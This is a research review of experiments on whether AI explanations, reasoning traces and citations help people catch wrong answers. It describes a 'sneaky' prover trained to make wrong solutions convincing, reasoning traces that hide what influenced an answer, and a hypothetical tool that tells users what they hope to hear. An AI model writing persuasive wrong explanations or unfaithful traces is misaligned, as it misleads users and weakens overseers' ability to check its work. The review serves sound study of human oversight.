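Almost anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but checking a medical scan takes knowledge, such as where the prostate is and what a tumour looks like. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists' finding that a person with the right answer can persuade the rest of a group only under certain conditions. The group needs shared concepts and enough information to solve the problem. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Someone who asks an answer engine about an unfamiliar subject may not recognise a correct solution, however clearly the engine presents it.

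An explanation can also be accurate but leave out information the user needs to catch the error. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the user wants the exit with the shortest route. The AI can draw a valid path to the wrong exit, and the user can't tell from that path that another exit is closer. They predict that showing the shortest path to every exit would help, but have not tested this. The user would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit. Similarly, a research assistant might accurately describe one trial in which a drug worked and omit five in which it didn't. A user who checked the description against that trial would find nothing wrong.

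An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In a maze task, an AI may pick the correct exit but draw a path to it that goes through a wall. A user who notices the bad path may reject the correct answer, and to avoid that mistake, the user has to solve the maze from scratch.

For some tasks, nobody can check the AI's answer when the decision is made. Two loan applicants may submit identical applications, yet one repays and the other defaults. If an AI gives both the same recommendation, it will be right about one and wrong about the other, and no explanation based on their applications could show which.

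Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. Someone who is 60% accurate is sensible to follow an AI that is 99.999% accurate, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the user can expect the AI to do better. This is a fairer way to judge the user, but it would also count blind acceptance of a very accurate tool as appropriate, so it cannot show whether an explanation helps people notice the tool's errors.

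### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can also try to train models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on grade-school maths problems. They call a solution "legible" if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

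To prevent this, they set up a game between a large model, the "prover", and a much smaller one, the "verifier":

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
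3. The verifier trains again with the prover's new solutions added to its examples, and the cycle repeats.

Ideally, the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every incorrect solution that a model similar to the prover could write. Real models only approximate this. Training worked with a verifier sized to use about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not with one that used a ten-thousandth or as much as the prover.

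Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as they had been before training, and more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the benefit carried over to humans even though the verifier was a small language model. However, the main result is people's average accuracy, which does not show separately how often they caught the helpful prover's mistakes.

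The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and people got worse at spotting them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so the training that made correct solutions easier to check also taught the model to write more convincing wrong ones.

The model trained to write legible solutions was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the first model and 80% for the second. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns to get the right answer, and a "translator" then rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check, without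 changing the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

A translator could do harm by making the solver's wrong solutions look better. Kim and Lee's reward discourages this to some extent, because when the solver is wrong, the reward is lower for a very convincing version than for a mildly convincing one. But they used small, older models and did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. They also acknowledge that the earlier method may have done badly in their experiment partly because their version of it did not let the model reason before writing its solution.

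*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research in this area either uses verification to train models or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. It develops a mathematical model in which the checker can make mistakes. It also describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 system in which a program with fixed rules questions the AI model about each of its answers. This removes the need for a careful user, but only for tasks where someone can write such a program.

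### Critiques that point to possible errors

Most explanations support the AI's answer, but a model can also write a critique that points out possible flaws in it. This could make checking easier, because the user can look at one suspicious passage instead of searching the whole answer.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave model-written critiques to people evaluating answers. The evaluators found more minor, major and critical flaws in about the same amount of time, with the largest increase in minor ones. The critiques were especially good at drawing attention to things an answer had left out, which an explanation in favour of the answer is unlikely to do. The increase in critiques about accuracy was smaller.

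People also rated answers lower when they saw critiques. A model that found fault with everything would lower ratings too, so this does not show that people judged the answers more accurately. The participants were practised evaluators, and the model had learned from critiques written by the same group. An ordinary user might find it harder to tell a serious flaw from a trivial or mistaken complaint.

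## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A program that highlights words in a review can only point to words that are already there. A language model explains its answers in prose, so it can introduce facts, quotations and arguments that the user has never seen, some of which may be false.

Language models tend to write fluent explanations whether or not the answer is right. In conversation, people may take a muddled explanation as a sign that the speaker doesn't know the subject, but a model can explain a false claim clearly. It can also argue for almost any answer on request. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues had to write arguments for wrong LSAT answers by hand. A few years later, researchers could ask a model why a claim was true and then why it was false, and often get a plausible paragraph each time.

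Human preferences also shape these explanations, because developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train the model to write more like the preferred ones. People who can't check the facts may prefer the answer that sounds better supported, so this training can reward convincing explanations as well as accurate ones.

### Explanations compared with source passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check claims better with a model's explanation or with passages from the source. The explanations came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The 80 participants each judged 20 claims from a set of 200, half of which were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them as misleading as possible.

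One group of 16 people saw only the claims. The other four groups, also of 16, saw one of the following as well:

- ten Wikipedia passages that a search model had picked out
- ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation
- both the passages and the explanation, with citations linking the two
- two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false

ChatGPT received the ten passages before it wrote anything. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 59.5% to 78%.

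People judged claims correctly 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. Overall, explanations look like the better tool because they were faster and about as accurate, but the results differ between claims that ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Discernment |
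|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 29 points |

An accuracy of 35% on wrong verdicts means that people accepted the other 65%. (Some groups did not see ChatGPT's verdict. For them, the last column shows how much more often they agreed with its right verdicts than with its wrong ones.)

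When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they probably didn't notice anything unusual. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

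When people did catch a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

When the verdict was wrong, adding the passages to the explanation raised people's accuracy from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved time.

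For 18.5% of the claims, the passages did not contain all the evidence a reader needed. ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 68% on these claims, and people's accuracy fell too, including among those who read the passages. People who read passages were also more confident than people who read only explanations, even when their answers were wrong.

### Arguments for both verdicts

Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with a single explanation to 56% with two. But on claims it got right, their accuracy dropped from 87% to 73%. People became better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but their overall accuracy, weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, fell from 74% to about 69%.

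Without a verdict to follow, people had to judge which argument was better, and a model can make the wrong side look strong by inventing a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that rank when arguing for the claim and gave the correct one, fifth, when arguing against it. Both arguments sounded confident, and someone who didn't follow baseball had no way to tell which was right.

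People said in 42% of their written reasons that they had compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. This was a useful clue, but a more capable model might remove it by arguing either side equally well.

### Explanations that argue for the wrong verdict

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, who were right about only 49% of them without help. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having an older model, GPT-3, write explanations for both verdicts on every headline. The paper calls an explanation "honest" if it supports the correct verdict and "deceptive" if it supports the wrong one. GPT-3 wrote both kinds by completing sentences that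 began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so "deceptive" does not imply that it intended to deceive.

The study's 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from the AI and could change their answer. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of right and wrong verdicts.

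| Wrong feedback from the AI | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

These figures are regression coefficients for belief on the five-point scale. The explanations made the wrong verdicts more harmful, but most of the harm came from the verdicts themselves. Removing the explanations but keeping the verdicts would reduce the total effect by less than a third.

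Danry and colleagues filtered GPT-3's output to keep explanations that were relevant and not repetitive, because they wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best. The explanations they tested were therefore probably more convincing than GPT-3's typical mistakes.

Danry and colleagues also found, in a comparison they had not planned, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may work like false news, which can spread because it is novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that if people's initial ratings are roughly right, they have more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one.

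The study also looked at whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be correct. Suppose a headline falsely claims that a city has banned bicycles. "The council passed a law forbidding bicycles on every street" is a valid argument for the headline, even though the law does not exist. "Many cyclists have had accidents" is an invalid argument, because it could be true without any ban.

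People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. On true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People may need a better argument to believe a false headline than to doubt a true one. However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, which could account for part of the result.

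Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This could help with the cycling accidents example but not with the invented law, which readers can't reject without knowing or looking up whether the law exists.

Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to judge it.

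### Fact-checks of political headlines

A fact-checking tool can also return an uncertain verdict. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) examines how such verdicts affect people, using ChatGPT 3.5's responses to 40 real political headlines. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines but confirmed very few of the true ones.

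| | ChatGPT called it true | Unsure | ChatGPT called it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers showed the headlines to 2,159 people in the United States. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it on social media. The researchers measured discernment as the percentage of true headlines that people believed (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones.

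| Fact-checks | Change in discernment for belief | Change in discernment for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's, shown on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Written by a person | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines, but none of the changes from its fact-checks was statistically significant, while both changes from the human fact-checks were. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to help in the same way.

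The evidence for the harm in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When people saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, their belief in the four true headlines that it had labelled false fell by 12.8 points. Their belief in the two false headlines for which it gave an uncertain verdict rose by 9.1 points. The first result fits Danry and colleagues' finding that wrong verdicts reduce belief in true headlines. The second is weaker evidence because a single unusual headline could have produced it.

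The comparison with human fact-checks does not show that people prefer human explanations, because the two conditions differed in other ways. The human fact-checks always gave a clear, correct verdict and also indicated whether the publisher was trustworthy. The team tested them about a year after the rest of the experiment. Participants who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks knew that ChatGPT wrote them, while those who saw the human fact-checks did not know who wrote them.

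People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe the false headlines they checked than the ones they didn't. The gap was 29 points even for headlines that ChatGPT correctly identified as false. DeVerna and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the fact-checks caused the belief. People may have checked headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the verdict. If so, optional fact-checks may often reach people who have already made up their minds.

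### What newer models might change

These three experiments used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are much less accurate than current models. The overall result in DeVerna and colleagues' study is especially likely to change with a newer model, because it depends on how many true headlines the model could confirm. ChatGPT 3.5 had no information about recent events. A model that searches the news could confirm more of the headlines, and DeVerna and colleagues recommend testing this.

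Better models would also make explanations look more useful in Si and colleagues' experiment, even if people became no better at catching errors. Compared with passages, explanations made people agree with right verdicts 8 points more often and with wrong ones 19 points more often. At those rates, explanations lead to more correct decisions than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time (0.19/(0.19 + 0.08)). ChatGPT's accuracy was slightly above this threshold. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people's decisions would be almost 7 points more accurate with explanations than with passages, but people would still accept 65% of the wrong verdicts.

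An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Length may matter too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

Newer models may also leave fewer clues to their errors. Many of the people who caught ChatGPT's errors in 2023 did so because it contradicted itself. A model that contradicts itself less often will probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may look sound. Danry and colleagues expect that people could use more advanced models to produce deceptive explanations far more persuasive than GPT-3's.

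### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace gives users more to check than a short explanation does, because they can look for the step where the model went wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice such errors. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

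GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and the researchers checked it for errors. They left some reasoning traces unchanged and put one error into each of the others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

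| Trace | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, but fewer than half noticed a missing step. A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction on the page because the reader has to work out what the argument needs. Some participants may also have thought the step was too obvious to mention. People who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12 on average, about the same as people who saw a trace with no error.

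A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. The rate was 50.4% for hedged traces, 47.0% for neutral ones and 40.5% for confident ones. These rates appear to include traces with no added error, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. However, the drop was largest for missing steps. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, so a company that tested tone with a trust questionnaire would not have found a problem.

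People also reported more errors when the verdict itself was wrong. (Moral questions don't have agreed answers, so "wrong" here means that the verdict differed from the label in the dataset that supplied the situations.)

| Trace | Reported an error when the verdict was right | Reported an error when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
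| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Disagreeing with a verdict seems to have made people more willing to report errors, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They reported more errors in flawed traces, but also far more in traces that had none. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 51 points for contradictions when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong, and the figures for the other two errors are similarly close.

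People may notice even fewer errors in everyday use than they did in this study, because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning trace contained an error.

Participants saw only GPT-4V's writing, so the experiment does not show how people respond to reasoning from newer models. However, Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that missing steps, the kind of error people are worst at noticing, were the most common flaw. GPT-5.2 classified the flaws, and human reviewers agreed with it in 92% of the cases they checked.

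A second model could check the trace for the user, but models struggle with missing steps too. The same six models caught between 30% and 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the traces that had none.

### When a trace is not a record of the reasoning

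Even a trace with no errors may not be faithful, because something that it never mentions may have influenced the answer.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces disclose what influenced their answers. The study added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the options. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may do better or worse. The test also covers only one kind of influence. On a problem that a model can't solve without working through the steps, the trace may matter much more to the answer.

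Afroogh and colleagues point out that an explanation that captured everything a complex model computes would amount to the model itself, which nobody could read. A readable trace therefore has to leave things out, and the reader can't tell whether the missing parts affected the answer.

Suppose someone asks an AI research assistant whether a used car is reliable and mentions that they have already paid a deposit. The tool answers yes, and its trace discusses repair costs, owner surveys and safety ratings. The user checks several of these facts and finds them all correct. But if mentioning the deposit changed the answer, the tool might have said no to someone who was still undecided, and cited different, equally accurate facts. A user who reads the trace as a record of how the tool reached its answer will think the evidence about the car determined it. They may then rely on the tool for their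 next purchase and again reveal which answer they hope to hear.

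## Do citations help users reject wrong answers, or only raise trust?

Citations can help users reject wrong answers and also raise trust, even in the same experiment. In one experiment, links to accurate pages helped people reject wrong answers, although most participants never opened a link. Links also tend to raise people's ratings of an answer, and people may not notice when a link is broken or irrelevant.

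### Accurate sources with right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial response was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it 9 of those times. Over the whole study, people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer at first but found the mistake after checking the sources.

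This study was too small to measure an effect, so Kim and colleagues followed it with an experiment on 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The response was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants this or whether their own answers were correct, and asked them not to search the web themselves.

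ChatGPT wrote the explanations. When an answer was wrong, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. The links came from Perplexity AI, an answer engine, and all led to real, relevant pages. These pages tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who opened a link had a good chance of finding the error.

| What people saw | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Discernment |
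|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 3.0 points |

Each question had only two answers, and people accepted 82.8% of Theta's wrong answers when they came with only an explanation. Negative discernment means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, which meant Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones.

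Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues do not report the rise for right answers as significant by itself.

Adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when the answer had no explanation, and by about 6 points when it had one. The difference between these reductions was not significant, though it could mean that explanations distract people from the sources. Even in the best condition, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

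Participants saw some answers with sources and some without, which may have made missing sources look suspicious. In written comments, 29 people said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. Users of a tool that never cites anything would not see this contrast, so they might accept its answers more readily than participants accepted Theta's unsourced ones. If so, the experiment understates how much sources reduce acceptance of wrong answers and overstates how much they raise acceptance of right ones.

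### Higher ratings, fewer errors accepted

Participants also rated their confidence in their own final answer and how well Theta had justified its answer. Both ratings rose when Theta gave sources, even when it was wrong.

| Wrong answers without an explanation | No sources | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own final answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.90 |
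| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 65.3% | 47.1% |
| Accepted the wrong answer | 78.2% | 68.2% |

The ratings alone might have suggested that sources make wrong answers more convincing. Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved, since some of it came from people who found the error and rejected Theta's answer. But sources raised the ratings less for wrong answers than for right ones. For right answers without an explanation, sources raised the rating of Theta's justification from 2.58 to 4.45.

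The drop in follow-up questions may matter more in everyday use than in the study, where participants could write a follow-up question but never saw a reply. With a real answer engine, a follow-up question is another chance to find a mistake, and people who saw sources were less interested in asking one.

### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that had sources. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the responses that included any.

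| | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the question wrong 63% of the time. They may have missed the relevant passage, or found it and believed Theta anyway. Kim and colleagues do not report which. Of all the cases where Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants opened a source and rejected the answer in only about 9%.

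These comparisons do not show how much opening a source helps, because participants chose whether to open one. People who clicked may have been more careful or already doubted the answer. They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

When Theta was wrong, people who had sources but opened none still did slightly better than people who had no sources. They account for a little under half of the benefit of sources on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking, but people who opened none spent hardly any longer on a question than people who had no sources, so this doesn't obviously explain the difference. They could still see the web addresses, and one such as the CIA World Factbook's might have helped someone remember the answer. The researchers did not test the difference, so it could also be due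 to chance.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT argued that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it argued that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

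People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, but they still accepted most of them (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). Si and colleagues and Park and colleagues also found that contradictions are among the errors people notice most.

The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions and were not randomly assigned. Those questions may have been easier, which would explain part of the difference. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment also can't show whether people would reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation. That matters because Kim and colleagues suggest having software find contradictions and highlight them for the user.

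### How accurate does the tool have to be?

Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points (*a*) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points (*b*). The break-even accuracy, using the earlier formula b/(a + b), is therefore 4.6/(11.0 + 4.6), or about 30%.

| Change to the display | *a* | *b* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an explanation to a bare answer | +11.0 | +4.6 | 30% |
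| Add sources to a bare answer | +6.2 | −10.0 | None (better at any accuracy) |
| Add an explanation to an answer with sources | +6.5 | +8.7 | 57% |
| Add sources to an answer with an explanation | +1.7 | −5.9 | None (better at any accuracy) |
| Replace sources with an explanation | +4.8 | +14.6 | 75% |

Sources improved decisions on both right and wrong answers, so they help however often the tool is right. Adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources helps only when the tool is right more than about 57% of the time. The last threshold, 75%, is close to the threshold of about 70% for choosing between ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' experiment.

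The same averages give the share of correct decisions that people would make with tools of different accuracy.

| Tool accuracy | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 80% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| 95% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

People do best with sources alone when the tool is right half the time, but with both when it is right 95% of the time, even though they then accept 77% of its wrong answers instead of 68%.

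These thresholds are calculated from raw averages, and Kim and colleagues did not test any of them. Small changes in the averages can change the thresholds a lot. If explanations had raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points instead of 4.6, the first threshold would be 42% instead of 30%.

Using hard questions probably makes explanations look better than they usually would. People accepted only 67% of bare right answers because many seemed implausible, which left explanations a lot of room to help. On easier questions, *a* would probably be smaller and the threshold higher. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate tool, but they might learn to accept nearly all of its answers.

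### Do random citations raise trust?

Kim and colleagues' sources were accurate, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested what happens when citations have nothing to do with the answer. They invited 303 people to each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and were cut to three sentences where necessary. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five, depending on their group.

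The researchers, not GPT-4, supplied the citations. They searched Google for pages related to each answer and treated the top results as valid citations. Some participants instead got random citations, which came from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over a number.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, which suggests that having a citation mattered more than how many there were.

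The paper's results don't establish the abstract's claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. The supplement gives the following estimates, adjusted for participants' characteristics.

| Comparison | Difference in trust (1–10 scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid citations compared with none | +0.394 | 0.091 |
| Random citations compared with valid ones | −0.268 | 0.087 |
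| Random citations compared with none (by subtraction) | +0.126 | Not reported |

People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Subtracting one estimated effect from the other suggests that random citations raised trust by about an eighth of a point compared with no citations, but Ding and colleagues did not test this difference. It is not much larger than the two estimates' standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

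The one direct comparison between random citations and no citations covered only the random citations that people had checked. Answers with those citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. Because the average is slightly lower with random citations, this comparison cannot support the claim in the abstract. It also leaves out everyone who saw a random citation but didn't check it, and a meaningless citation would be most likely to raise trust in that group.

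The drop in trust for random citations is puzzling too. Random and valid citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. If the whole drop of 0.268 came from the roughly 10% of answers that people checked, trust in those answers would have to be nearly 3 points lower. But trust in checked answers was 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for answers with citations. People might have stayed suspicious after finding one bad citation, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a change and found none.

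Some of the difference may therefore come from who happened to be in each group or what they asked. Each participant rated ten answers, but the analysis treats the ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

Ding and colleagues also report that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. They counted hovering the mouse over a citation as a check, whether or not the person then read the page. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so the result does not show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues' own theory predicts that people with doubts would check more, since it treats trust as a willingness to stop monitoring.

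The experiment did not vary or measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct. If most of them were right, the extra trust in answers with valid citations may have been deserved.

### Broken and irrelevant links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that used real answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. The 4,927 participants resembled US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. Each saw answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them.

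Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. The average of these ratings was the measure of trust. They also rated, on the same scale, how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References compared with none | +0.091 | +0.121 |
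| One bad link compared with all valid links | −0.021 | −0.008 |

References slightly raised both the trust and sharing ratings. In the main analysis, these effects looked very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Li and Aral then reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often a difference this large appeared by chance. This gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, which are still significant but weaker evidence than the main analysis suggested.

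Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are incorrect or "hallucinated", but their test was milder than that sounds. For seven of the nine searches, they made a second version of the answer with only one link replaced by a bad one. Five of the replacements were broken links and two led to irrelevant pages, so none led to a convincing page with false information. Each participant in the references group saw three of these altered answers.

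Trust ratings hardly changed when an answer had a broken or irrelevant link. The estimate for broken links is precise enough to rule out a large drop in trust. The estimate for irrelevant links is much less certain, because only two searches had them. Their effect on trust could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link might cancel the whole benefit of having references.

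People probably didn't react to the bad link because they didn't open it. Participants with references clicked only 0.33 more times per page than participants without them, or about one extra click every three pages, and not necessarily on the bad link. So the experiment shows that people trust an answer with a bad link they probably haven't opened, but not whether they would still trust it after discovering that the link was bad.

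Li and Aral did not vary whether the answers were right, but two of Google's original answers contained errors, and the researchers left these out of the comparison between good and bad links. One, about government policy to fight inflation, recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so anyone who read the title carefully could have spotted the mistake. Yet inflation was one of only three subjects on which references significantly increased trust. This is a single question, but it is the closest the experiment comes to showing that references can raise trust in an answer they undermine.

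### When people open a mismatched source

In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. They could click a button to open the chatbot's source, which either supported its answer or was a working link to an unrelated page. After opening the source, participants adopted about 58% of the answers when it supported them and 16% when it was unrelated.

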